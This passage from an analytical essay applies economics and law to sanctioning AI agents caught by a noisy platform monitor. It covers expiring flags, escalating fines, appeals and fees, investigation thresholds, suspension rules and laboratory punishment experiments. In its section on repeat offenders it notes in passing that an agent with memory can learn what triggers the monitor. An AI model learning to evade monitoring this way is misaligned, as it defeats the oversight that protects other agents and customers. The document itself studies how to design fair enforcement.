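Radner lets B grow faster than √R, so this chance approaches zero, but more slowly than R, so the room for slacking becomes a negligible share of the whole. If both sides are patient enough, they can come as close as they like to full cooperation. They need no binding contract, because the agent also stops cooperating if the employer stops paying the agreed wage. Radner had already reached an approximate version of this result for long but finite relationships in *Monitoring Cooperative Agreements in a Repeated Principal-Agent Relationship* (1981).

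Patience matters because reliable evidence takes time to collect, and the delay weakens the threat of punishment. Review strategies don't entirely avoid this problem. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025), in *Non-Recursive Dynamic Incentives*, found that under a technical condition, as agents become more patient, the inefficiency that remains under review strategies is of the same order as under schemes based on public signals.

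On a platform, the fresh start corresponds to letting flags expire. Suppose the platform in the running example expels an agent on its third flag but wipes all records every ten rounds. It then expels about 4 honest agents in 50 rounds instead of 77. An agent that offends in every round still commits only about five harmful acts before it is expelled.

The drawback of letting flags expire is that an agent that offends rarely enough may stay indefinitely. Suppose an agent commits one harmful act in every ten rounds. If flags never expire, it receives its third flag after about 38 rounds and about four harmful acts. If flags expire, it has a 0.8% chance of removal in each block of ten rounds, so on average it lasts more than 1,200 rounds and commits about 120 harmful acts.

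Fixed blocks also create a safe period. Radner observes that an agent has no reason to make an effort for the rest of a review once it has met its quota or fallen too far behind to pass. Similarly, an agent with no flags after eight rounds of a ten-round block can offend in the last two without risking expulsion. A rolling window, in which each flag expires ten rounds after it occurred, prevents this because late flags carry over, but it would expel about 10 honest agents instead of 4. Radner suggests two other fixes, a bonus for successes above the quota and a penalty phase that lengthens with the shortfall.

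All of this assumes that luck in one period is independent of luck in the others. Radner's proof does not generally hold if the agent learns something at the start that keeps affecting results. A monitor that permanently misreads one model's habits would break the same assumption, and letting flags expire would only delay the third one.

### Why punishment happens when nobody has cheated, and why it should end

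A credible system will punish some agents even when all of them obey the rules. Green and Porter (1984) showed this in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* for a cartel, a group of firms that agree to hold back production to keep prices high. Each firm sees the market price but not what the others produce, so a low price may mean somebody cheated or demand was weak. In the model, the firms agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price falls below it, they all compete normally for a fixed time and then resume the agreement.

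In equilibrium no firm cheats, so every firm knows that a low price came from weak demand. They punish anyway, because if they excused low prices, a firm could overproduce without consequences and the agreement would no longer hold. Punishment deters cheating as long as the gain from cheating is no greater than the added chance of triggering a punishment multiplied by the profit a firm would lose in it.

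Green and Porter give an example with a 2.5% chance of a false trigger each week and ten-week punishments, figures close to estimates for the American rail freight cartel of the 1880s. The firms cooperate for 40 weeks on average and then compete for ten, so cooperation holds 80% of the time. An earlier model by Friedman used a harsher threat: firms that suspected cheating would never cooperate again. Without errors, this threat does no harm because nobody has to carry it out. With a 2.5% weekly error rate, cooperation would last 40 weeks on average and then end permanently.

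Retaliation between individual agents has the same weakness. Under tit-for-tat, each of two agents copies the other's last move, so one misread action can start alternating retaliation that continues until another error breaks it. If each agent instead forgives a random third of apparent offences, the retaliation ends after two rounds on average, counting each retaliatory move as a round. Forgiving strategies outlast strict ones when mistakes occur because they let agents resume cooperating.

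Too much forgiveness weakens the deterrent. Suppose the platform suspends an agent for ten rounds after every flag and then lets it return. An honest agent that keeps working spends about 17% of its time suspended, and an agent that offends whenever it can spends about 86%. An agent loses five units of ordinary work per suspension, so the threat deters only harmful acts that gain less than 0.58 × 5 = 2.9, compared with 11.6 under expulsion. An agent with more to gain would offend and accept the suspensions. The platform can at least suspend one agent and leave the rest alone, whereas the cartel's members could not single out a suspect and had to punish everyone.

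### Should penalties rise with each offence?

Iwasa and Lee (2013) give the main condition for escalating penalties in their title, *Graduated punishment is efficient in resource management if people are heterogeneous*. An agent's record can help distinguish it from others only if agents differ. If every agent were equally likely to offend and to be flagged, a second flag would show only that the agent had been unlucky twice.

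*Escalating Interest in Escalating Penalties* (Miceli, 2012) gives one version of the sorting mechanism. An enforcer cannot tell apart offenders who gain different amounts from the same act. Some gain so much that no available penalty will stop them, and punishing them is costly. A high penalty from the start would incur that cost repeatedly, so the enforcer may do better to start with a low penalty and raise it only for those who offend.

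Penalties can also rise with the size of a violation. Shimao and Nakamaru (2013), in *Strict or Graduated Punishment?*, simulated the evolution of cooperation among players who choose how much to contribute to a shared good. Graduated punishment produced more cooperation when players met at random, but strict punishment did better when they dealt only with neighbours. Under strict punishment, any player below a neighbour's standard receives the full penalty, so when one player raises its standard, those around it immediately contribute more. By analogy, graduated penalties would suit a large open market better than a small group of agents that trade with each other daily.

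Much of the economic theory of law enforcement, however, reaches the opposite conclusion. Emons (2001), in *A Note on the Optimal Punishment for Repeat Offenders*, models people who can offend twice and cannot pay more than their total wealth. The enforcer wants to prevent every offence while catching as small a share of them as possible. The best policy is to take all of an offender's wealth for the first offence and nothing for the second. An offender pays the first fine with probability p but pays the second only after being caught twice, with probability p², so money reserved for the second fine deters less.

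The tempting plan under this policy is to offend once and, if caught, offend again without further penalty. If each offence gains b, the plan has an expected gain of b + pb and an expected fine of pW. It stops being profitable when p reaches b / (W − b). With W = 20 and b = 4, the enforcer must catch 25% of offences. Two equal fines of 10 would require 40%, and fines of 5 and then 15 would require 80%. Anderson, DeAngelo and colleagues (2015), in *Penalty Structures and Deterrence in a Two-Stage Model*, tested a related prediction experimentally and found that falling fines reduced risky behaviour more than rising ones.

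Nobody in the 2001 model is punished by mistake, and its results depend heavily on this assumption. The next table applies four schedules to the running example over two rounds. The fines total 20, and the agents act in both rounds.

| First fine, second fine | Expected cost to a harmful agent | Expected cost to an honest agent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 0 | 16.8 | 0.79 | 21 |
| 10, 10 | 12.0 | 0.40 | 30 |
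| 5, 15 | 9.6 | 0.20 | 47 |
| 0, 20 | 7.2 | 0.008 | 900 |

Emons's policy, in the first row, penalizes both harmful and honest agents the most. Rising fines deter less but fall more selectively on the guilty, because an honest agent is far less likely to be falsely flagged twice than once.

If the platform is not already using its maximum penalties, it can keep the deterrent and protect honest agents by raising the fine for a second conviction and lowering it for the first. Two fines of 6 cost an agent that offends in both rounds 7.2 on average, and so does a fine of 3 for the first conviction and 13 for the second. The rising fines nearly halve the expected cost to an honest agent, from 0.24 to 0.12. Emons attributes the general argument to Chu, Hu and Huang, who found in 2000 that slight escalation lowers the cost of wrongful convictions without changing deterrence. The argument depends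 on agents offending more than once, since the deterrent to a single offence falls by half in this example.

Emons later added accidental offences to the model in *Escalating penalties for repeat offenders* (2007). In this version, fines should still fall with each offence if the gain from crime is small, but rise if it is large. Rising fines make honesty more attractive, since an honest person who has one accident pays less, but they do not make crime less attractive.

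The models also differ in how they limit penalties. Emons limits the total that an offender can lose, so raising one fine means cutting the other. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *On Offense History and the Theory of Deterrence*, limit the fine in each period. They find that treating repeat offenders worse can be optimal, because someone considering a first offence knows that a record will make any later sanction more severe. This is weaker support for escalating penalties than it appears because, as Miceli points out, repeat offenders in their model pay the maximum both times, and the lenient treatment goes to people whose first offence comes in the second period.

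Theorists also disagree about whether repeat offenders are harder or easier to catch. Mungan (2009), in *Repeat Offenders*, argues for harsher treatment of people who learn to evade detection. Dana (2001), as discussed by Emons and Miceli, assumes that enforcers watch known offenders more closely, which makes it optimal to lower the penalty with each repeat offense. Either could happen among AI agents, since an agent with a memory can learn what triggers the monitor and a platform can check flagged agents more often.

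Smaller changes in assumptions can also reverse the answer to whether penalties should rise for repeat offenders. *A Model of Optimal Fines for Repeat Offenders* (Polinsky and Rubinfeld, 1993) distinguishes four cases by what offenders gain. Penalties may rise in one, may fall in another and stay the same in two. *Optimal Penalties for Repeat Offenders* (Endres and Rundshagen, 2016) finds that the best schedule depends considerably on whether the game has a last period. After reviewing this literature, Miceli concludes that escalating penalties are so common in important part because people feel such penalties are right, which purely economic models miss.

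For a society of AI agents, the assumption about errors probably matters most. False flags outnumber true ones in the running example, so a model without false flags leaves out most of the agents that the platform would punish. The case for starting with small penalties is therefore stronger here than in the standard theory of crime. But it still requires repeated offences, a record that an agent can't escape by returning under a new name, and a first offence whose harm the society can tolerate.

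### When to skip the ladder

Rubinstein limits the 1979 result to offences that a person might commit periodically. A crime such as murder does too much harm for the law to wait for a record, so the law must either risk punishing an innocent person or accept a weaker deterrent.

Miceli's model shows where the line falls. In its simplest case, a share α of potential offenders gain g from an act and would stop if the penalty reached g, while nobody can deter the rest. Each act does harm h, and imposing a penalty costs society c per unit. Letting the first offence go and punishing the second is cheaper than a high initial penalty only if

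αh < (1 − α)cg.

The left side is the harm from first offences that an early penalty would have prevented, and the right side is the saving on punishment. If 80% of offenders are deterrable, escalation is worthwhile only when the harm is less than a quarter of the cost of imposing the penalty. The inequality fails once the harm is large enough.

The running example gives a similar rule for agents that do not respond to penalties. Suppose each wrongful expulsion costs 20 units and each harmful act costs others h. Over 50 rounds, the best flag on which to expel an agent is then:

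- the first, if h is above about 218;
- the second, if h is between about 109 and 218;
- the third, if h is between about 36 and 109;
- the fourth or a later one, if h is lower.

Sending a spam message is among the least serious violations, and deleting a customer's only copy of its records is among the most serious. A platform can therefore set different escalating penalties for different violations and apply the final penalty immediately for the most serious ones.

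Even when the accusation is grave, a first strong flag means only a 62% probability of guilt, so immediate expulsion will expel many innocent agents. It also comes too late for the first victim, because the monitor flags a harmful act only after it has happened. If the damage would be irreparable, the platform should instead stop the action before it takes effect, for example by holding a large transfer or a mass deletion until someone has checked it. A false alarm then delays an honest agent's action instead of getting the agent expelled.

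## Theory: appeals and reversible exclusion

A platform cannot check every risky action before allowing it, so it will still expel some honest agents, and an appeal gives them a way back. Suppose that for 50 rounds the platform in the running example expels every agent on its first flag, and then hears one appeal from each expelled agent. If the reviewer overturns 80% of wrongful expulsions and 10% of correct ones, about 498 of the 623 expelled honest agents return and 125 stay out. Two of the 20 harmful agents also return. Both reversal rates are assumptions, and the rates on real platforms may be quite different.

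The platform could also hear each appeal immediately, and the monitor may then flag a returning agent again later. Under this rule, the platform permanently removes about 178 honest agents in 50 rounds, and each harmful agent commits an average of 1.85 harmful acts before removal instead of 1.67. That spares about 120 honest agents for each additional harmful act, compared with 24 for ignoring weak flags and 11 for waiting for a second flag. This requires about 910 reviews, and the comparison assumes that a review takes no time.

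### Why the losing party starts the review

A platform could spend the same money on more careful first decisions, but it would have to apply the extra care to all 1,000 acts in a round, while at most 32 expelled agents can appeal after the first round. These agents may also know whether they broke the rule, which the platform does not. Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, argues that appeals use this knowledge at low cost because the higher tribunal hears only some cases. This explains why legal systems let the disappointed party start an appeal instead of having the higher tribunal choose the cases.

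The cost of appealing does the sorting. If returning is worth 20 units, a wrongly expelled agent expects to gain 0.80 × 20 = 16 from an appeal, and a rightly expelled one expects 0.10 × 20 = 2. When an appeal costs more than 2 and less than 16, only the wrongly expelled agents file. In general, let g be the gain from winning, q and r the chances that the reviewer overturns a wrongful and a correct sanction, a the agent's own cost of preparing the appeal, and b the platform's fee. The two groups separate when

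rg < a + b < qg.

Some fee will achieve this as long as q is greater than r. If preparing an appeal is already too expensive, b can be negative, which makes it a subsidy.

Honest agents also pay the fee and take it into account before they act. The table assumes that preparing an appeal costs nothing and that the reviewer decides at once.

| Arrangement | Useful acts withheld | Harmful acts deterred |
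|---|---|---|
| No appeal | 40% | those gaining less than 12 |
| Free appeal | 8% | those gaining less than 10.8 |
| Fee of 3 | 14% | those gaining less than 12 |
| Deposit of 3, returned to winners | 9% | those gaining less than 12 |

The deposit works best here. It keeps guilty agents from appealing, so deterrence is as strong as it was without appeals, and most honest agents get their money back.

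Sorting also affects how much a review is worth. If only wrongly expelled agents appeal, each review recovers an average of 16 units, so the platform can spend up to that much on it without a loss. If everyone expelled in the first round appeals and each harmful act does 28 units of damage to others, the limit drops to about 8, because the reviewer also hears appeals from guilty agents and readmits a tenth of them. The fee matters less over time, because by round 50, 97% of the expelled agents are honest and the fee only prevents two harmful ones from returning.

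One difficulty with this account is that if only innocent agents appeal, a reviewer who knows this has no reason to reject any appeal. Guilty agents would then start appealing too, and appeals would no longer separate the innocent from the guilty. Edward Schwartz criticised the model in *A Comment on The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*. Shavell (1996), in *Reply to a Comment on The Appeals Process*, traced the dispute to the assumption that the appeals judge considers only what happened at trial and infers nothing from the fact that somebody appealed. A platform could approximate this by giving the reviewer the case file but no statistics about who appeals, though a reviewer model trained on past outcomes might still learn that appellants tend to be innocent.

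### Where the sorting fails

A language model can write an appeal with very little compute, so without a fee every expelled agent will file one. Repeated appeals are a worse problem, because if the platform decides each one independently, a harmful agent with a 10% chance of success each time has a 65% chance of winning at least one appeal out of ten. The platform has to limit the number of appeals per sanction or charge for each one.

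Operators with little money may be unable to pay an appeal fee even when they are sure to win. A flat fee also works badly when agents have different amounts at stake. It has to be more than 10% of the most any guilty agent would regain and less than 80% of the least any honest agent would regain. No fee can do both if the first amount is more than eight times the second. For example, a fraudster whose account is worth 200 will pay any fee up to 20, but a small honest shop with 20 at stake will pay no more than 16. Scaling the fee to each agent's trade would help, if the platform can measure it.

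The sorting also depends on agents knowing whether they are guilty. An agent that keeps no memory of its actions may know only that 38% of the agents flagged in the first round were guilty. It then puts its chance of winning at 0.62 × 0.80 + 0.38 × 0.10 ≈ 53%, which makes an appeal worth about 10.7 units. Guilty and innocent agents in this position therefore make the same choice. Operators who keep logs can check what happened before they file. The fee still deters an agent that cheats on purpose under an operator who knows about it.

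Screening appeals is an alternative to charging for them. *On the Design of the Appeals Process* (Shavell, 2010) compares a full appeal with a preliminary step in which the appeals court decides whether to hear the case. Society should allow no appeal when the chance of success is very low, use the preliminary step when it is moderate, and go straight to a full appeal when it is high. In the running example, if everyone appealed, about 65% of appeals against expulsion on a weak flag would succeed, compared with 37% for a strong flag. The platform might send weak-flag cases directly to full review and have a cheap model screen the others.

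Shavell also notes that society may benefit from a reversal in ways the appellant does not, for instance when the reversal makes new law. Similarly, when an appeal exposes a fault in the monitor, one operator pays for it but every agent that behaves the same way benefits, which is a reason to subsidise test cases.

Appeals can improve first decisions even when nobody files one. According to Shavell (2006), in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, the threat of review leads adjudicators to make better decisions, and the process costs little when they can foresee and avoid decisions that would provoke an appeal. A human moderator may worry about a record of reversals. Such a record has no effect on a language model acting as judge unless its developer trains it on reversals or replaces it when they mount up, so on an automated platform the threat has to influence the people who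 run the model.

### A reviewer that shares the first judge's errors

An 80% success rate requires a reviewer who can catch the first judge's mistakes. Two copies of one model may misread the same evidence in the same way. Suppose some share of the wrongful expulsions comes from misreadings common to both judges, and the reviewer upholds all of these expulsions and overturns 80% of the rest.

| Share of errors in common | Wrongful expulsions overturned | Honest agents still excluded | Harmful agents returned |
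|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 125 | 2 |
| 25% | 60% | 249 | 2 |
| 50% | 40% | 374 | 2 |
| 75% | 20% | 498 | 2 |
| 100% | 0% | 623 | 2 |

Shared errors also narrow the range of workable fees. When the judges share 75% of their errors, a wrongly expelled agent expects to gain only 4 units from an appeal, so a fee of 5 stops every honest appeal, even though it would work well with an independent reviewer. When they share more than 87.5%, guilty agents are more likely to win than innocent ones, so no fee can deter the guilty without also deterring the innocent.

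Operators whose agents the model misclassifies may learn that appeals are hopeless and stop filing them. The platform would then record few appeals and few reversals, just as it would if its monitor were accurate.

A second appeal helps less when another copy of the same model hears it, because copies tend to share errors. With independent reviewers, two rounds of appeal leave 25 honest agents excluded and readmit about four harmful ones. If all the judges share half of their errors, two rounds leave 324 honest agents excluded. A platform gains more by changing what the reviewer knows or how it reasons, for example by providing signed logs that the first judge never saw, or by giving the appeal to a person or another developer's model. A person who reads only the first model's summary of the case may still repeat its mistake.

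### When to dismiss, investigate or sanction

An appeal is one stage in a longer process that may include an automatic flag, a closer look and a hearing. *Multistage Adjudication* (Kaplow, 2013) works out when an enforcer should move a case from one stage to the next. Each further stage produces more evidence but costs money, some of which the accused pays even if the enforcer later clears them. Kaplow mostly sets appeals aside, but notes that each level of appeal can count as a further stage, especially where the parties may introduce new evidence.

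An enforcer should continue with a case instead of dropping it only if

deterrence gain > chilling cost + continuation costs.

The first two terms compare harm deterred with useful work lost, as in Kaplow's model of evidence thresholds, but here each act prevented also saves expected legal costs. Continuation costs are everything the enforcer and the accused spend from this point on.

Some enforcers can also impose the sanction immediately. The test then reverses, and further inquiry is worthwhile only if

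chilling gain > deterrence cost + continuation costs.

Here the gain comes from sparing people hasty sanctions, but deterrence weakens because some guilty parties will now escape.

Suppose that strong flags in the running example always lead to expulsion. For a weak flag, an investigation costs the platform 1 unit and keeps the agent from working for four rounds, which costs it 2. The platform then expels 90% of the guilty agents it investigated and 10% of the innocent ones.

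| Response to a weak flag | Useful acts withheld | Harmful acts deterred |
|---|---|---|
| Dismiss | 10% | those gaining less than 8 |
| Investigate | 16% | those gaining less than 12 |
| Expel immediately | 40% | those gaining less than 12 |

Investigation deters as much harm as immediate expulsion, because the work a guilty agent loses offsets its chance of escaping. Investigation raises withholding by six percentage points compared with dismissal. Half of that increase comes from the four lost rounds and would occur even if investigators never convicted an innocent agent.

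Compared with dismissal, investigating prevents four harmful acts per round, which are worth an average of 10 to the agents that would have committed them. It also chills useful acts worth about 8 in total, and the 14 or so investigations cost about 42. Under Kaplow's first test, the platform should investigate if

4 × (h − 10) > 8 + 42,

which means a harm h above about 22. Compared with immediate expulsion, investigating restores useful work worth about 66 per round with no loss of deterrence. Since 66 is more than 42, investigation is better however large the harm. That would change if each case cost the platform more than about 2.7 units, at least in Kaplow's basic model, where the sanction itself costs society nothing.

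Several of Kaplow's conclusions bear on how a platform should arrange its stages:

- The evidence that reveals most for its cost should come first. Checking a signed record takes a moment and may settle the case, whereas questioning an agent's customers is slow and harms the agent's trade.
- The standard for continuing need not become stricter at each stage. By a late stage the platform has already spent most of the money, which favours finishing the job.
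- If the final stage convicts too readily, earlier stages may need to drop more cases. A final stage that is too strict does not automatically justify leniency earlier.
- An accused party may prefer to accept a sanction if fighting it would cost more. An innocent agent facing a warning worth 1 unit would take it to avoid an investigation worth 2, and on a platform with graduated sanctions that warning would count towards its next penalty.

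Kaplow also prefers to deter through sanctions rather than procedure, because sanctions fall only on parties found liable, while procedure burdens everyone the enforcer investigates. *Deterrence in Merger Review*, which models how American agencies examine company mergers, predicts that recent policy changes that toughen the process will deter more good mergers than bad ones.

### Excluding an agent before the facts are known

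While an investigation runs, the platform has to decide whether the agent may keep working. Courts face the same kind of choice when one side asks for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until the trial. In June 1985 a manufacturer of surgical staplers told dealers that American Hospital Supply was no longer its distributor. The distributor sued and won an order that kept the contract in force until the trial. On appeal, Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, approved choosing the option with the smaller expected harm from a mistake, and cited a 1978 article by Leubsdorf on the subject.

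Applied to a platform, the Leubsdorf–Posner rule is to suspend an agent if

P × H_v > (1 − P) × H_a.

P is the probability that the agent is guilty. H_v is the irreparable harm to others if the platform lets a guilty agent continue, and H_a is the irreparable harm to an innocent agent if the platform suspends it.

Suppose a purchasing agent is flagged, which makes the probability of guilt 38%, and checking will take a day. In that time a guilty agent would divert $1,000 of its customers' money, while suspension would cost an innocent one $300 in trade. The platform should suspend the agent, because 0.38 × $1,000 = $380 exceeds 0.62 × $300 = $186. If the bank could recover $800 of the diverted money, only $200 of the loss would be irreparable, and the platform should let the agent continue, because 0.38 × $200 = $76 is less than $186. If the platform then promised to repay an innocent agent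 $200 of its lost trade, suspension would be correct again, because 0.62 × $100 = $62 is less than $76.

In the stapler case, the distributor had posted a $5 million bond to cover the manufacturer's losses if the order turned out to be a mistake. A platform could ask anyone who reports an agent for a similar deposit, which would also discourage false reports.

Other judges and scholars objected to putting this in a formula. In a separate opinion in the Seventh Circuit's *Ball Memorial Hospital, Inc. v. Mutual Hospital Insurance*, Judge Will called the method novel and preferred the traditional standards. Mullenix's *Burying (With Kindness) the Felicific Calculus of Civil Procedure* places it in the tradition of Jeremy Bentham's attempts to impose mathematical logic on law. Posner had already conceded that judges usually cannot quantify the factors, and offered the formula as an aid to analysis,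 not a new legal standard. A more serious limit for platforms is that the rule weighs only the case at hand and leaves out how the prospect of suspension affects other agents' behaviour, the focus of Kaplow's analysis.

That omission matters less where agents do not respond to penalties, and there the benefit of reversible exclusion is clear. If the platform uses the four-round investigation described above and then expels the agent or lets it return, acting on a weak flag in the first round is worthwhile once a harmful act does about 9 units of harm to others. Expelling the agent at once is worthwhile only when that harm reaches 32 units. The platform can act on weaker evidence because in most of its mistakes an innocent agent now loses 2 units of work instead of about 22.

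### Suspension, quarantine and repair

How an exclusion ends determines what it accomplishes. A fixed-term suspension ends on a set date, regardless of what anyone has learned by then. It takes few resources, but without a review or a change in the agent it mostly postpones harm, unless the threat of suspension makes the agent or its operator more careful.

Quarantine ends with a finding, so it is useful when the platform can learn something in the meantime. In the purchasing example, suppose a cap on payments prevents 90% of the diversion and blocks 30% of an innocent agent's trade. The expected loss from both kinds of error is then about $94, compared with $186 under full suspension and $380 if the platform does nothing. Johnson's deadline for quarantine matters because without one, a slow investigation penalizes an agent that nobody has decided to punish.

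Restoration on proof of repair keeps an agent out until its operator shows that the cause of the violation is gone. This is the only version that makes a harmful agent's return depend on a change in the agent, and researchers have begun to test such paths with language models. But an innocent agent has no fault to repair, so it could stay out longer than a guilty agent with an obvious bug, or its operator might have to alter something that worked. The platform should therefore also accept proof that no fault existed, which amounts to an appeal. Repeated attempts are a problem here too, because an unrepaired agent with a 20% chance of passing each test, independently of earlier attempts, has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

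A procedure for lifting an exclusion also works only if people use it. The stapler manufacturer claimed that the injunction had driven it into bankruptcy, but Posner was sceptical because it had never asked the trial judge to lift the order. An agent that the platform has shut out entirely may be unable to ask, so its operator should also have the right to apply.

### What a reversal leaves behind

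Suppose that the reviewer takes ten rounds to decide an appeal, which costs the expelled agent 5 units of work. Some customers have gone elsewhere by then, and the agent earns half its usual income for another 20 rounds, losing 5 more. A reversed expulsion then costs 10 units instead of nothing. With a free appeal that corrects 80% of mistakes, the expected penalty for a useful act is

0.02 × (0.20 × 20 + 0.80 × 10) = 0.24,

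so honest agents withhold 24% of their useful acts, compared with 8% when a reversal restores everything. If the reviewer corrected every wrongful expulsion, they would still withhold 20%, which is half the figure for a platform with no appeals at all. This remaining cost may explain why some developers stayed wary of Gemini even after Google reversed its mistaken suspension.

Damage to reputation is harder to estimate. Posner thought the sudden telegram might lead dealers to suspect the distributor of unethical conduct, but he gave this little weight because it was speculative and a retraction might have cured it. He took more seriously the risk that dealers would refuse to buy from the distributor to stay out of the dispute, while the distributor was holding between $10 million and almost $30 million of unsold staplers. Trading partners of an expelled agent have the same reason to avoid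 it, and some may have copied the expulsion into their own blocklists, which a reversal on the platform would not update. The injunction required the manufacturer to tell the dealers that American Hospital Supply was still its distributor. A platform can likewise send its correction to everyone who received the original notice.

Compensation can cover much of the remaining loss. If the platform repaid the full 10 units to every agent that won an appeal, withholding would fall from 24% to 8%. Guilty agents that won would also be paid, but this would weaken deterrence only slightly. Harmful acts would be deterred if they gained less than 10.8, rather than 11.4. Late payment is a greater problem. The court recognised that damages from the $5 million bond might arrive too late to save the manufacturer. Similarly, a small operator whose only agent is out of work for ten rounds may close before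 the platform pays.

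## Laboratory experiments with people

The calculations so far assume that agents weigh the risk of a mistaken sanction before they act. Economists have tested how people respond to that risk in laboratory games, where the experimenter sets the error rate and knows who is innocent. Honest players contribute less when they can be punished by mistake, as the theory predicts. However, people also punish readily on weak evidence, and the punishment often destroys more value than the group loses from missing contributions.

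### The public goods game with punishment

Most of these experiments use the public goods game. *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt* (Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni, 2010) reports a version run at the University of Bonn, in which four players each receive 20 tokens per round and choose how many to put into a shared pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each player. Contributing a token therefore makes the group as a whole 0.6 tokens richer but the contributor 0.6 poorer, so a player who cares only about money contributes nothing. Each player ends the round with 32 tokens if everyone contributes everything, but with only 20 if nobody contributes.

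In a second stage, players can pay to punish one another. Each token spent takes three from the target. In earlier experiments, Fehr and Gächter found that people punish even though it costs them money, that they mostly target low contributors, and that contributions rise as a result. But players in those experiments saw exactly what everyone else had contributed.

In this game, contributing is both the useful act and the only way to obey the rule, so a contributor who holds back for fear of mistaken punishment becomes an offender, whereas an honest agent on a platform can turn down a risky but permitted job without breaking any rule. The game can show that wrongful punishment reduces useful behaviour, but it cannot separate the chilling of useful behaviour from weaker deterrence as clearly as Kaplow's model does.

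### Punishing on weak evidence

Grechenig and colleagues recruited 192 people, mostly undergraduates, and kept them in the same groups of four for ten rounds. Each player saw a signal of every other player's contribution. In three treatments, players could punish each other, and the signals were accurate always, 90% of the time or half the time. An inaccurate signal was a random number. In a fourth treatment, signals were accurate half the time and nobody could punish. Each treatment had 12 groups. The researchers took a fifth set of results, with accurate signals and no punishment, from an earlier experiment in the same laboratory.

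To compare these signals with the monitor in the running example, suppose that a reported contribution below 10 counts as a flag. A player who contributes nothing then draws a flag about 19 times as often as one who contributes everything if the signals are 90% accurate, and about 3 times as often if they are 50% accurate. This likelihood ratio is 30 for the monitor.

| Signals | Punishment possible | Average contribution | Share of opportunities to punish that players used | Average earnings per round |
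|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | yes | 16.8 | 12.8% | 36.7 |
| Right 90% of the time | yes | 16.4 | 17.5% | 35.5 |
| Right 50% of the time | yes | 11.3 | 25.2% | 31.2 |
| Right 50% of the time | no | 8.8 | – | 35.3 |
| Always right | no | 9.2 | – | 35.5 |

The earnings include ten extra tokens per round that players could spend on punishment or keep.

Players punished about twice as often when half the signals were wrong as when all were right. Each punishment was slightly milder, at 1.84 points instead of 2.20, but not by enough to offset the higher frequency. The researchers had expected people to punish less as the evidence got worse, in line with the maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Players would have earned more if nobody had been able to punish.

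Even the 90% signals removed most of the benefit of punishment. Contributions stayed almost as high as with accurate signals, but in the last five rounds groups achieved only 44% of the possible gains from cooperation, compared with 69% with accurate signals. The 44% was not significantly better than the result without punishment.

There is also direct evidence that contributors cut back. The researchers controlled for the punishment each player had received and found that, among players who had given at least their group's average, the next contribution fell by 1.4 tokens more with 50% signals than with accurate ones. With 90% signals it fell by 0.5 tokens more, though the statistical evidence for this was weaker. Players who had given less than average showed no such change. Noise alone doesn't explain the drop, because contributions without punishment were about the same whether or not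 signals were accurate. Fear of wrongful punishment may be only part of the explanation, since a contributor who expects free riders to escape punishment also has less reason to give.

Punishment had the same effect whether or not the signals were reliable. Each point of punishment led an above-average contributor to give about 0.5 tokens less in the next round, and a below-average contributor to give about 0.7 more. Players never learned whether a wrong signal had caused their punishment, and they did not seem to give their punishers the benefit of the doubt.

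Grechenig and colleagues conclude that an enforcer should impose the full sanction if the evidence is good enough and none if it is not, rather than a milder penalty when evidence is weak. This challenges graduated sanctions, but the experiment did not test penalties that increase with repeated offences. The game shuffled players' labels every round, so nobody could wait for a second offence by the same person.

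### Harsher penalties with the same error rate

Ambrus and Greiner (2011), in *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, varied the severity of punishment in a longer game. In it, 339 students at the University of New South Wales played in groups of three for 50 rounds. Each player contributed all 20 tokens or none, and a contribution paid 10 tokens to every member of the group. In the noisy treatments, the public record of a contribution had a 10% chance of wrongly showing "no contribution", but the record of a non-contributor was always correct, so every error counted against a contributor.

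A third of the groups could not punish. Another third had the regular option, in which each token spent on punishment removed three from the target, up to what the target earned that round. The rest had a strong option, in which each token removed six, with no such limit.

| Punishment | Contribution, accurate records | Contribution, noisy records | Earnings, accurate records | Earnings, noisy records |
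|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 | 4.0 | 22.8 | 22.0 |
| Regular | 12.4 | 9.6 | 23.7 | 19.1 |
| Strong | 17.6 | 16.0 | 25.5 | 23.5 |

With accurate records, harsher punishment led to higher contributions and earnings. With noisy records, earnings were lowest under regular punishment and about the same under strong punishment as under none. The loss from regular punishment is less certain than it appears in the table, because it is statistically significant in a regression but not in a direct comparison of group averages (p = 0.32). In the same kind of comparison, groups earned significantly more with strong punishment than with regular punishment (p = 0.03).

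Regular punishment was mild enough that many players still kept their tokens, so others went on punishing them throughout the game. Strong punishment deterred more free riding, and players spent less than half as much on it as on regular punishment. This suggests that on a platform with a noisy monitor, a light penalty that never rises could be worse than a severe penalty or none. Penalties that rise with each offence might do better, but players in this experiment could not use them.

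Accusations were also less reliable when players contributed more often, even though the error rate was 10% in both cases. Under strong punishment, players contributed about 80% of the time, so about 29% of the "no contribution" records were false. Under regular punishment, they contributed less than half the time, and only about 8% of these records were false. If everyone had contributed, every such record would have been false, as in Green and Porter's cartel, where firms punish one another although none has cheated.

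Based on the averages that Ambrus and Greiner report, contributors received roughly 60% of their punishment in rounds when their record was correct, so false records were not the main reason they were punished. Some of this punishment may have been revenge for earlier rounds, but contributors with good records were also punished in the first round, when there was nothing to avenge. A more accurate monitor would not stop this punishment of contributors with correct records.

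Contributors were less likely to contribute again after being punished. The effect was weaker if their record had been wrong, which suggests that people forgive punishment based on bad information more easily than punishment for no apparent reason. A wrong record alone had no measurable effect on whether a player contributed in the next round.

### How much of the loss is chilling?

In these two experiments, earnings lost to lower contributions can be separated from earnings lost to punishment. When the average contribution falls by one token, average earnings fall by 0.6 tokens in the Bonn game and 0.5 in the Australian one. A point of regular punishment destroys four tokens, one from the punisher and three from the target, and a point of strong punishment destroys seven. The table applies these rates to the reported averages and compares each noisy treatment with the same treatment without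 noise.

| Experiment and noise | Loss from lower contributions | Loss from extra punishment | Total loss per player per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grechenig and colleagues, 10% wrong signals | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Grechenig and colleagues, 50% wrong signals | 3.3 | 2.2 | 5.5 |
| Ambrus and Greiner, regular punishment | 1.4 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| Ambrus and Greiner, strong punishment | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

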